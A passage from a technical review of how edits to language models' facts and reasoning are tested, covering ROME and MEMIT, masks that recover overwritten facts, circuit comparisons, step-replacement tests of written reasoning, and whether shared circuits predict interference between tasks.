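The researchers also examined the model's internal states before and after editing. Before editing, they ran GPT-2 Large on prompts with the wrong subject, such as Messi instead of Santos, and replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its output from the run with the right subject. They measured how far this restored the model's preference for the right country when they asked it about citizenship, and for the right final answer when they asked it the whole question. Of 720 heads, 54 had a noticeable effect. Of these, 14 mainly affected the country, nine mainly affected the final answer, and 31 affected both.

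The heads that mainly affected the country were in earlier layers (median 23) than those that mainly affected the final answer (median 31). This is causal evidence that the two steps depend partly on different components. But it comes from the unedited model, so it doesn't show how the edited model reaches its answers.

The researchers only observed the model after editing it. Its internal states differed increasingly from the original ones in deeper layers. With the logit lens, the researchers also found that the new bridge entity's median rank at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34.

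These observations show that the edit made the new bridge entity much more prominent, as we would expect if the model used it in the next step, but they don't show that the model does use it. At the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual ranking of possible next words, so the bridge entity would also rise if the edit had taught the model to produce that word without using it, a common failure among the models that Shi tested. The growing difference between internal states doesn't distinguish these two cases either, because any edit that changes the output must change some of the states that lead to it.

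MCircKE's high accuracy on chains makes the intended explanation more plausible. Swapping the bridge entity in the edited model would test it directly. For example, if an edit made Santos a citizen of Japan, the tester could swap Japan for France and check whether the model named the French head of state.

### Does the old fact survive?

An edit can also change an answer while leaving the old fact in the weights. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tried to recover old facts without using the original weights. They trained a mask, a grid of ones and zeros that switches off some of the weights in an edited layer. The training favoured masks that made the old answer more likely than the new one, switched off few weights and kept the model's output close to the original.

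For ROME, a single mask trained on 3,000 separate edits reversed 82% of 1,700 unseen edits on GPT-2 XL, 79% on a three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2 and 68% on Qwen2.5-7B. Masks for MEMIT reversed between 70% and 78%. In most cases, the masks switched off less than 10% of the layer's weights. "Reversed" means only that the old answer became more likely than the new one, but the model's top prediction also matched the original model's in 60% to 78% of cases.

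The unseen edits involved the same ten relations as the training edits, so the mask might have learned something about those relations. Holmov and colleagues therefore tried the ROME mask on ten other relations, where it still reversed 77% of edits on GPT-2 XL and 59% on LLaMA-3.2.

Switching off a few weights restored many old facts that had not been used to create the mask, which would be unlikely if the edits had erased those facts. Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress old facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal, and attention heads in later layers carry so much of it forward that it outweighs the old fact. On GPT-2 XL, the edited layer's contribution to the new answer was about 35 times its normal contribution to an original fact. The mask removed this signal and the surge in later attention, but had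 much less effect on the other MLPs.

They also claim that this shared mechanism is necessary for edits. With the mask in place during editing, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. The drop is large, but "necessary" is too strong because more than a third of the edits still worked. Testing a random mask of the same size would help show how much of the drop comes from just disabling that many weights.

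Similarly, a reasoning-level edit may leave the faulty inference in the model, where it could return in another context. A tester could train a mask on edits to several reasoning patterns, then apply it to an edit of a different pattern. If the old mistake comes back while unrelated inferences stay intact, the edit probably suppressed the faulty inference without replacing it.

### Comparing components before and after an edit

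Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, measured which components support the new answer. They define the contribution of a component $c$ to an answer $y$ as

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the residual stream before the component adds its output. They turned each version of the stream into word probabilities with the model's final unembedding step. They then compared the contributions before and after editing, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits for each method in GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B.

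In successful edits, attention in the middle and late layers contributed most of the increase in the new answer's probability. Attention and MLPs both reduced the old answer's probability. This partly agrees with Holmov and colleagues, who also found that later attention plays a major part.

Some of the apparent suppression in the second finding could be a side effect of measuring probabilities, which must add up to one. A component that only raises the score for "London" makes "Washington" less probable, even if it doesn't change the score for "Washington".

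Cao and colleagues also found a similar pattern when they put the new fact into the prompt and left the weights unchanged. The pattern may generally occur when a model switches to a new answer, in which case we can't use it to check whether an edit produced the intended computation.

They also intervened, but in unedited models. Shifting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 of GPT2-XL towards the new fact produced the new answer in 98% of cases, compared with only 3% for the MLP outputs. So shifting attention outputs in those layers is an effective way to change an answer. Testing whether ROME or MEMIT edits depend on those outputs would require swaps in the edited models.

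### When the reading tool fails on edited weights

A more detailed check is to compare individual features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable topic. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) identified these features with a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that imitates a model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features. They used the same transcoder before and after a MEMIT edit to build attribution graphs, which estimate how much each feature contributed to the answer, and looked for features that had appeared or disappeared.

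An edit to Gemma-2-2B changed the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. After the edit, a feature that responds to "Louvre Museum in Paris" disappeared, and one that promotes "Italy" appeared at the last token of the tower's name. Features for Caesar and for Romulus and Remus also appeared. This suggests that the edit introduced related ideas as well as the word "Rome".

But the raw comparison flags too many features. Across 500 edits, 94% of the features in the average edited graph counted as new. Friedman and Song therefore measured how much features moved on questions about other subjects, whose answers the edit should not affect. They used these movements as a baseline and kept only features that moved more than nearly all of them. This left 14% of the new features. Some features also changed in many unrelated edits. One was among the top results in 12 of 25 edits, at the position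 where MEMIT writes its change, so it probably reflects the editing method rather than the edited fact.

The more serious problem is that the transcoder was trained to imitate the unedited model. Its replacement score measures how much of the path from the question to the answer runs through features the transcoder can identify, rather than through its errors. After an edit, this score fell by about 0.3 on questions about the edited fact but hardly changed on questions about other facts. With ten edits in the same model, it fell further, from 0.47 to 0.36. More training on the edited model did not repair the damage from a single edit.

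The tool is therefore least reliable on the edited questions, which are the ones the tester needs it for. If a feature seems to disappear, the model may have stopped using it, or the transcoder may have stopped detecting it. Testers should report how well such a tool works on the edited questions as well as its average quality.

For 24 edits, Friedman and Song checked the flagged features by activating or suppressing groups of them in the unedited model. Activating the top 5% of new features raised the new answer's score by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by overall influence. The two selections worked about equally well for suppressing the old answer. These features can therefore influence the answer, but as with the steering experiment, the result doesn't establish that the edited model uses them to reach its answer.

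### Self-repair

Internal interventions can also mislead. One reason is self-repair, in which backup components take over from a disabled one. Hu and colleagues, citing Rushing and Nanda, note that the amount of self-repair varies between inputs.

Swapping in another country reduces this problem because later components receive a normal value instead of a missing one. It also lets the tester predict a specific answer, "Paris", which self-repair is unlikely to produce, though it might restore "London". If the result is still unclear, the tester can hold later components at their original values to measure the direct effect, or disrupt the suspected backups together with the main component.

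In an edited model, a backup may also contain the old fact. Removing the state for the United Kingdom might then make the model answer "Washington" again, which would be evidence that the edit left another route unchanged.

Even a clear effect doesn't show what a component does. Hu and colleagues recommend deriving several predictions from the component's supposed role, including some about what should stay the same. For example, swapping in France should change the answers about the capital and official language of Mathews's country, but not the answer about which sport he played.

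### Dormant pathways

A swap can also change the answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. This can happen when the tester replaces only part of a state, especially a part found by searching for the largest effect.

A model's state might consist of two numbers, $(u, w)$, where $u$ tracks the country but doesn't affect the answer, and $w$ affects the answer but is always zero in ordinary use. The state is $(1, 0)$ for the United Kingdom and $(-1, 0)$ for France. Copying the whole state from one country to the other changes only $u$, so the answer stays the same, which correctly shows that the model doesn't use this information about the country.

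Now suppose the tester swaps only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The base has the value $1/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction and the source has $-1/\sqrt{2}$. The new state is

$$(1, 0) + \left(-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\frac{(1, 1)}{\sqrt{2}} = (0, -1).$$

The swap changed $w$ from 0 to −1, although it was 0 for both countries. If a negative $w$ happens to favour "Paris", the test will seem to confirm that the model uses the country. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reports that Makelov and colleagues warned of such illusions in 2024 and that Wu and colleagues published counterarguments.

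The tester can guard against this by copying the whole state as well as the selected part, and by checking whether the new state resembles any that occur in ordinary runs. In the example, $w = -1$ would be a clear warning. An unusual state does not always mean an illusion, though, because a partial swap can produce unusual combinations even when the model uses the pathway.

### Alignment maps that fit any model

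To test an algorithm, we also have to decide which internal states correspond to its variables. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the task with two pairs of objects. No group of its neurons matched the algorithm's intermediate steps, but rotating the network's internal coordinates made the steps visible. Such a translation between coordinates is called an alignment map.

If the map is too flexible, the test becomes meaningless. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly broad assumptions, for any algorithm and any network that solve the same task, some map matches the two. One assumption is that each layer still contains all the information about the input. A sufficiently complex map can then compute the predicted answer itself and select a state that makes the network give that answer.

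Their experiments show that this is a practical problem. In one task, a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%, although they had learned nothing. The test examples were separate from those used to fit the map, so holding out examples is not enough to prevent the problem.

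One response is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. In the same task, these scored nearly perfectly only in the fully trained model. This restriction assumes that models encode their intermediate values linearly. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that clearly broke this assumption for a variable in an algorithm, but small recurrent networks do break it. Another response is to fit the same kind of map to a random network, or to an arbitrary algorithm, and report how much better the real case scores.

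As a further check, the tester can fit the map on the unedited model, using people whose citizenship the edit doesn't change, and then freeze it so that it can't adapt to the edit. If swapping in France through this map turns "London" into "Paris", that is good evidence that the edited model uses the new country in the same way as the old ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because a frozen map can stop working on edited facts, just as the transcoder did. The tester should then try copying the whole state, which needs no map.

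## How are edits to written reasoning tested?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If an edited model is asked for the capital of Eddie Mathews's country, it might write that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom, and then that the country's capital is London. The bridge entity, the United Kingdom, now appears in the text as well as in the activations between layers, so a tester can read or even replace it without access to the model's activations.

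Writing out the reasoning may also help edits to early layers, which often fail when the model identifies the subject only after the edited layer. Everything the model writes goes back in at the first layer, so once it has written "United States", an edit at layer 5 can still supply "Chicago" as the capital.

An edit can change the written reasoning, the answer, or how much the answer depends on the reasoning. A model might state the new fact and still give the old answer, or give the new answer after reasoning that supports the old one. A tester can catch both mismatches by reading the output. But the model might also write the right steps and reach the right answer without using those steps. The tester can only detect this by changing a step and checking whether the answer changes.

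### Reading an edited model's reasoning

An edit has more chances to fail when a model writes out its reasoning. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) edited facts in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model further trained in written reasoning. After a single edit, this model gave the new answer 36% of the time with ROME and 43% with AlphaEdit. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which answers more directly, gave it 80% and 83% of the time.

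One edit by Ren and colleagues made Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles. The model's reasoning began with "Dagobert?", then said "Wait, no" and settled on Clovis I. Ren and colleagues see such cases as a return of outdated knowledge, but Clovis is also wrong, since Eteocles is a son of Oedipus in Greek myth. The edit seems to have led the model to associate Eteocles with Frankish history without settling who his father was.

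The same experiments give weak support to the idea that writing out reasoning helps early-layer edits. On questions that follow from the new fact, such as the same relation in reverse, ROME raised the reasoning model's accuracy from 4% to 18%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached 9%, although it recalled the new facts far more often. But the reasoning model had no such advantage with AlphaEdit (9% against 10%), and it could write up to 1,024 tokens while Llama could write only 50.

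*CRANE* scores the model's written reasoning. Its main measure, Grounded Success, requires the right answer and reasoning that explicitly bases it on the new fact. Another measure checks whether the model uses the new fact as an intermediate step in a chain. A language model judges both. The more common method, teacher forcing, feeds the model the target answer word by word and checks each prediction, so the model never writes reasoning. For one editor, WISE, the two methods' scores differed by 99 percentage points on Vision-R1 when the image contradicted the edit.

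*CRANE* also found that after either LoRA or ordinary fine-tuning, none of Vision-R1's outputs followed the expected format of a marked block of reasoning and then a marked answer. Only 18.5% of the outputs after LoRA, and 27.5% after fine-tuning, were garbled or repetitive. Most were readable, so a tester who looked only for the answer could have missed the change.

With Grounded Success, a judge can confirm that the new fact appears in the reasoning, but not that the answer depends on it.

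### Correcting the word where a solution goes wrong

An edit can also target the reasoning itself. In *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (CCA), Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) train a model to choose a better token at the point where its solution to a maths problem goes wrong. CCA starts with one right and one wrong solution from the same model. One is the model's default solution, which takes the most probable token at each step, and the other is randomly sampled.

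The simplest way to find the turning point is to take the first token where the two solutions differ, but that difference may not affect the answer. In a problem about absent pupils, one solution had a comma where the other had a full stop, and the model could still reach the right answer after either. CCA's better method, branching, gives the model longer and longer opening sections of the wrong solution and lets it finish by default each time. The pivotal token is the first one after which the model's final answer becomes wrong. In the absent pupils problem, it was "no" after "6 girls were absent, but", where the right solution had "the". If the default solution is the wrong one, the method instead finds the first token in the right solution that makes the final answer correct.

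Next, CCA learns a mask over the model's attention heads and the individual neurons of its MLPs. A mask value $m_i$ of 1 doubles the output of component $i$, and a value of 0 leaves it alone. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -(z_{\text{desired}} - z_{\text{undesired}}) + \lambda \sum_i m_i,$$

where $z$ is the model's score for a token, here "the" or "no", and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for including more components. The mask therefore selects a small set of components that favour the better token when amplified. Finally, CCA removes the doubling and trains the weights of those components alone, for up to 50 steps, to prefer the better token.

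The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems, using the branching method:

| Model | Unedited | CCA, masked components | CCA, all components | LoRA | Share of components in mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1 | 52.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 1.59% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 0.17% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 74.6 | 0.25% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2 | 78.6 | 78.4 | 79.7 | 0.44% |

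With the mask, the largest gain was 11.4 points, on Gemma-2-2B. Prakash and colleagues write that CCA changes "as little as 1.59%" of components, but 1.59% is the largest share in the table. Gemma-2-9B gained 7.4 points with only 0.17% of its components changed. Its errors also fell by 38%, compared with 19% for the 2B model.

Training only the masked components instead of all of them changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, sometimes raising it and sometimes lowering it. In MCircKE, by contrast, the choice of connections mattered a great deal. In this experiment, the choice of token mattered more than the mask. With the mask, branching beat the first-difference method by 1.8 to 8.5 points. So the experiment gives better evidence for where the written solution went wrong than for which components were responsible.

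Prakash and colleagues also checked for side effects on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). These are the changes in percentage points after CCA with the mask:

| Model | MMLU humanities | MMLU STEM | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.0 | +0.3 | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.2 | +0.8 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
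| OLMo-2-7B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| OLMo-2-13B | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.6 | −0.3 |

No score fell by more than 0.6 points with or without the mask, so these results don't show that the mask protected other abilities. Broad benchmarks can also miss narrow damage. The clearest sign of protection comes from the first-difference method on Gemma-2-9B, where the TriviaQA score fell by 4.0 points without the mask and 0.4 with it.

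### New problems from old templates

GSM-Symbolic has 100 templates, each with 50 problems that differ in details such as names and numbers. Prakash and colleagues split each template's problems into 26 for training, 4 for validation and 20 for testing. They trained each model only on templates where its accuracy was below 80%, but tested it on all 100.

Every template used for training therefore also appears in the test. For Gemma-2-9B, that was 26 templates. The other 74 were new to the edit, but the model already solved most of those problems, so they left little room for improvement. The model's overall gain of 7.4 points is 148 more right answers out of 2,000. If those all came from the 26 training templates, accuracy on them would have risen by about 28 points, and the edit would have done nothing for the rest. Separate scores for the two groups would show whether the edit also helped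 on new templates.

The test covers new content in a familiar problem, much like the generality score for logic templates, but not the same inference in a new kind of problem, in very different wording, in a longer solution or outside mathematics. A model could improve on the test by learning a turn of phrase. If most solutions to the problem about absent pupils contain "girls were absent, but", learning to prefer "the" after those words might be enough to improve the result.

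Holding out whole templates would be a stronger test. Gemma-2-2B had 78 templates below the 80% threshold, so a tester could edit it with 60 of them and test it on the other 18. CCA uses the validation problems to choose the final weights, so those problems should also come from the 60.

### Longer reasoning and better reasoning

*ThinkEdit* (Sun, Yan and Weng, 2025) edits a general habit instead of a particular inference. It reports that models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did badly when their reasoning was very short, which was surprising because short reasoning should go with easy questions.

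To find the source of this habit, they collected solutions to 1,000 school maths problems from GSM8K and compared those with more than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to those with fewer than 100. At each layer, they subtracted the average internal state for short reasoning from that for long reasoning, which gave a direction associated with length. They then picked the 4% of attention heads that pushed most strongly towards short reasoning and changed their output weights to remove that push.

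Sun and colleagues report an average gain of 3.34 points across several maths benchmarks, and 6.39 points on the shortest responses. In their main results, which cover three models on five benchmarks, the differences in overall accuracy average about 2.9 points. Half of that comes from one case, where the smallest model's accuracy on elementary maths questions rose from 68.5% to 90.7%. The unedited model had sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format, so part of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. On a larger 32-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose on the two easier benchmarks but not on the three harder ones.

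Did the models reason better, or only for longer? As a comparison, Sun and colleagues added the word "Wait" whenever the unedited model stopped reasoning before 500 tokens, which made it continue. These are the results for the 8B model on GSM8K:

| Method | Length of shortest 5% (tokens) | Accuracy on shortest 5% | Average length (tokens) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 73 | 88.9% | 597 | 82.3% |
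| Adding "Wait" | 132 | 88.2% | 670 | 84.3% |
| ThinkEdit | 110 | 96.3% | 928 | 89.4% |

Among the shortest responses, adding "Wait" produced more text than ThinkEdit but did not improve accuracy, so extra text alone was not enough. Across all responses, however, ThinkEdit's reasoning was 55% longer than the unedited model's, which could explain part of the overall gain in accuracy. Sun and colleagues found almost no change in length on average across all models and benchmarks, but length did increase on GSM8K, where most of the models' clearest gains occurred.

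Another weakness of comparing short responses is that the shortest 5% may answer different questions before and after the edit. If the edit makes the model reason longer on hard questions it used to rush, responses to easier questions will replace those responses among the shortest. Accuracy in that group would then rise even if no answer improved. A tester can avoid this by comparing the two models' accuracy on the same group of questions.

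Steering the models along the length direction, without editing their weights, also showed that longer reasoning is not always better. On GSM8K, longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10 points but lowered a 1.5B model's by about as much. Neither this experiment nor the edit tests whether the answers depend on the added steps.

### Replacing a written step

To test that dependence, a tester changes one step and lets the model continue. *Project Ariadne* (2026) puts it formally. For a question $q$ and written steps $s_1, \dots, s_n$, the new answer is

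$$a^* = f(q, s_1, \dots, s_{k-1}, s'_k, s^*_{k+1}, \dots, s^*_n),$$

where $s'_k$ is the replacement and the starred steps are those that the model writes after it. If the tester left the original later steps in place, the model could copy its answer from them. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by cutting off the reasoning after the corrupted step.

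Some tests measure only how much a replacement disturbs the original answer. *LIFT* (2025) defines a step's influence as

$$\log p(a \mid q, \mathbf{r}) - \log p(a \mid q, \mathbf{r}^{(i)}),$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the original reasoning and $\mathbf{r}^{(i)}$ has a different step $i$. A large drop shows that the change mattered, but a nonsensical step could also cause one by confusing the model.

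A replacement is more informative if it implies a specific new answer. *Breaking the Chain* (2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, such as adding up the marks on a grading sheet. A tester who changes a mark therefore knows what the new total should be. The tester can also correct a wrong mark and check whether the total improves.

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, applied this idea to chains of two to six facts about invented names. The prompt contained all the facts, including those needed to continue from the replacement name. When they replaced a name in Qwen3-4B's written reasoning, the model gave the predicted answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text unchanged and patched the model's internal state at that name, it gave the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with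 11.3% for patches at random positions.

They conclude that replacing text overstates how much the model's own computation relies on its written steps. That may be right, but the patch could also understate this reliance. It changed the state at only one layer, so earlier layers could still use the original name, and even a patch to the relevant fact in the prompt produced the predicted answer only 83% of the time.

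Reliance on written steps can also vary with the length of the chain. For the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the success rate of the internal patches fell from 68% on two-step chains to 30% on six-step chains, while for Qwen3-4B it stayed between 75% and 79%. Testers should therefore report results separately for each chain length.

An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the edited step, because the model may have corrected the error. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found self-correction in roughly 21–55% of responses from models trained to reason at length, compared with 3–15% for comparison models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), some models gave the right final answer after corrupted reasoning even when the researchers had removed the question, so they weren't just solving the problem again from the start.

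Paraphrasing a step is a useful control because it keeps the step's meaning, so it should not change the answer. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) includes both paraphrases and plausible but wrong steps written in the style of the original reasoning.

### Replacing a step after an edit

Step-replacement tests of edited models seem rare. The studies above examine how models reason in general. *LIFT* comes closest: it fine-tunes a model to make its answers depend more on its reasoning steps, but it doesn't edit a particular fact or inference. Most work on edited models involves reading their reasoning, as in *CRANE*, or intervening inside the network, as in *ACE* (2025).

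The method would transfer easily. Suppose an edited model writes that Mathews was a citizen of the United Kingdom. The tester replaces the country with Japan, removes everything after it, and lets the model continue towards the capital:

| Continuation | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Tokyo" | The answer follows the written country |
| "London", with no correction | The answer doesn't depend on the written country |
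| "London", after correcting the country to the United Kingdom | The model rejected the replacement, and the edited fact held |
| "Washington", after correcting the country to the United States | The model rejected the replacement, and the old fact came back |

A score that counted only "Tokyo" as a success would treat the other three results alike, although the third is evidence that favors the edit. For the same reason, training a model to follow every replaced step could make it worse at catching mistakes.

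As with swaps inside the network, the tester needs a baseline from the unedited model. If the edited model follows replaced countries less often than the unedited model but doesn't correct them more often, the edit has weakened the link between the reasoning and the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* keeps only cases with correct final answers, which makes sense for studying successful reasoning. That filter would remove the failures from a test of an edit, so the tester should report how many cases it excluded.

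To test an edited rule, the tester can insert the old mistake into the model's reasoning. After the aneurysm edit, for example, the tester could start the reasoning with "The scan shows no bleeding, so there is no aneurysm." If the model corrects this step more often than it did before the edit, the edit has probably improved its ability to recognise the faulty inference. To test CCA the same way, the tester could insert "no" after "6 girls were absent, but" and see whether the edited model can still recover.

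## Do shared circuits predict which tasks are harmed?

Testers can't check every ability of an edited model, so it would help to predict which ones the edit is likely to harm. Circuits might offer some evidence, because if two tasks depend on the same attention heads and MLPs, changing those components to improve one task could harm the other.

Two tasks can rely on many of the same attention heads. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In one, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at a school and that Robert gave someone a ring, and it should predict "Matthew". In the other, it reads about three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. When they took the most important 2% of attention heads for each task, 25 of 32 heads (about 78%) belonged to both circuits.

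The tasks look different, but both require the model to notice a repeated word and copy one of several candidates. By contrast, a circuit that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small for comparing years had almost nothing in common with the one for names. Merullo and colleagues traced only attention heads, so the 78% does not cover the MLPs that ROME and MEMIT change. They also say they have no exact way to quantify overlap.

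Attention heads found on one task can matter for another. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) picked eight heads in Pythia-410M using only strings of repeated letters. They then asked the model, in ordinary English, whether one claim had more reports in its favour than another. Switching off the eight heads lowered the model's accuracy on these questions by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random heads.

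Sharing a component does not make harm certain, though. Suppose an edit adds a rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ to an MLP's weight matrix $W$. For an input $x$, the output changes by

$$(W + uv^\top)x - Wx = u\,(v^\top x).$$

If another task's inputs are orthogonal to $v$, the edit changes nothing for that task, even though it uses the same MLP. If they point partly along $v$, the edit adds some of $u$ for that task too, and later layers may or may not react to it. Overlapping circuits therefore show where an edit could do harm, but finding out how often it does requires an experiment.

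### Measuring the distance between two circuits

Lei and colleagues tested this on reasoning patterns. They found a circuit for each pattern, measured how far apart the circuits were, edited one pattern at a time, and checked how much accuracy changed on the others.

To find the circuits, they used edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation to activation patching. Ordinary patching needs a separate run for every edge, or connection between components. EAP estimates the effects of all the edges together, using gradients. For edge $e$ and instance $k$ of a pattern, the estimate is

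$$\text{EAP}_k(e) = \left\langle \nabla_{v_e} s_\theta(d_k^{\text{clean}}),\; v_e(d_k^{\text{patch}}) - v_e(d_k^{\text{clean}}) \right\rangle,$$

where $d_k^{\text{clean}}$ is the original question, $d_k^{\text{patch}}$ is a corrupted version, $v_e$ is the activation on the edge, and $s_\theta$ is the log-probability of the right answer. Suppose the activation consists of two numbers, which change from (2, 1) to (0, 1), and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1). The estimate is −2 × 0.3 + 0 × (−0.1) = −0.6, so corrupting this edge should lower the log-probability of the right answer by about 0.6. Lei and colleagues averaged the estimates over ten instances and reversed the sign, which would give this edge a weight of 0.6. The 5% of edges with the highest weights form the circuit.

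*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) checked EAP against real patching in four models. Corrupting the top 400 edges for a task lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. EAP does find edges that matter more than random ones, although corrupting random edges also does a lot of damage.

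The choice of corrupted question also affects the result, because patching detects only what differs between the two questions. Lei and colleagues kept the premises but asked about the first statement in them instead of the goal. They describe this as fact-checking, so comparing the two questions should separate inference from recall. But in the mountain example, the first statement is that uplift shaped the land, and working out its status takes the same inference as the original question about erosion. If they applied the rule literally there, patching would largely miss that inference, and the circuit would mostly reflect which statement was asked about.

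They compared circuits using three distances. The weighted Jaccard distance, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, is

$$d_{\text{Jac}}(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}}{\sum_e \max\{w_i(e), w_j(e)\}},$$

where $w_i(e)$ is the weight of edge $e$ for pattern $i$, and the sums run over the edges in either circuit. Suppose three edges have weights (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for one pattern and (0.5, 0, 0.5) for another. The smaller weights add up to 0.5 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the larger ones to 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.4, so the distance is 1 − 0.6/1.4, or about 0.57. Identical circuits have a distance of 0, and circuits with no edge in common have a distance of 1.

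The edit distance adds up the differences between the weights and divides by the same total, which gives (0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4)/1.4, again about 0.57. The results match because the difference between two numbers is always the larger minus the smaller, so the two formulas are the same apart from the tiny constant. If both distances correlate with interference, that is only one piece of evidence.

Optimal transport distance rescales each circuit's weights to add up to 1, then finds the way of moving weight between edges that turns one set into the other with the smallest total of amount moved times distance. In the example, 0.1 has to move from the first edge to the third, and 0.3 from the second to the third. If the third edge is at distance 1 from the first and 0.2 from the second, the total is 0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.16. Two circuits that share few edges can therefore still be close if they use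 neighbouring components.

### What the correlation supports

Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on a few instances of pattern $i$ and measured the interference with each other pattern $j$:

$$\Delta_{i \to j} = \left| \text{Acc}_j(\theta_{\text{edit}(i)}) - \text{Acc}_j(\theta) \right|.$$

They fitted a straight line, $\Delta \approx \alpha + \beta d$, and found a negative slope for every distance measure. The further apart two circuits were, the less an edit to one pattern changed accuracy on the other. The correlation stayed negative across random seeds, amounts of editing and subsets of the data. They call this the Circuit-Interference Law and say interference is "directly proportional" to the overlap of the circuits.

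The correlation supports the claim that edits tend to interfere more when circuits are closer, which is weaker than proportionality. If interference were proportional to overlap, doubling the overlap would double the interference, and circuits with no overlap wouldn't interfere at all. If overlap is $1 - d$, this requires $\alpha + \beta = 0$. A line with $\alpha = 0.10$ and $\beta = -0.06$ also slopes downwards, but it predicts four points of interference between circuits with no overlap.

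Nor is interference the same as harm. Because of the absolute value, a fall from 60% to 50% and a rise from 60% to 70% both count as ten points. Li and colleagues kept gains and losses apart in their own experiments, where they fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on others. These are some of the results for Llama-3.2-1B:

| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | Overlap of circuits | Relative change in performance |
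|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (sentiment of reviews) | SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 40% | +52% |
| Yelp | KDE4 (translation into French) | 27% | −83% |
| SST-2 | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 26% | −61% |
| CoQA | KDE4 | 26% | −13% |
| CoQA | SST-2 | 25% | −5% |

Greater circuit overlap between tasks of different kinds was associated with greater losses in all four models. But the models usually improved when the tasks were of the same kind, so editing a shared circuit can help other tasks as well as harm them.

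The table also shows that overlap predicts harm only roughly, since overlaps of 25% to 27% went with losses of 5% to 83%. The size of the loss seems to depend heavily on the task used for training. In this model, fine-tuning on SST-2 reduced performance on the four unrelated tasks by 61% to 99%, while fine-tuning on CoQA reduced it by 2% to 13%. A correlation over all pairs can mix these differences with the effect of overlap, so it is better to compare how the same edit affects different tasks.

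Li and colleagues also froze the components that two tasks shared and fine-tuned the rest of the model, which preserved part of the performance it would otherwise have lost on the second task. This intervention is better evidence than a correlation. It would be most convincing alongside a control run that freezes the same number of unshared components, since freezing any components leaves less of the model free to change.

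Another problem is that the distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, but interference need not be. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that amplifying 15 neurons in layer 8 to help with arithmetic made the model's poetry 8 to 12 points less fluent. A change in layer 21 to help with poetry had no meaningful effect on arithmetic, by which point the model had already done the arithmetic. No single distance between the two tasks could predict both results.

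For the logic patterns, the correlation could arise without any shared reasoning. EAP measures each edge's effect on the log-probability of the right answer. If two patterns both have the answer "False", edges that generally promote "False" will appear in both circuits and make them more similar. An edit that makes the model more likely to answer "False" will also change accuracy on both patterns. A tester can check this by calculating the correlation separately for pairs of patterns with the same answer and pairs with different answers.

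### Separating circuits with REdit

If close circuits cause interference, moving them apart before an edit should reduce it. This is the idea behind REdit, which Lei and colleagues built from four parts:

1. **Contrastive reshaping.** Training changes the weights so that circuits for instances of the same pattern become more alike, and circuits for different patterns become less alike.
2. **Meta-learning.** The model takes five training steps on each of two sampled comparisons. REdit then moves the original weights a little towards the average of the two results and repeats this 200 times, which should favour changes that also suit new patterns.
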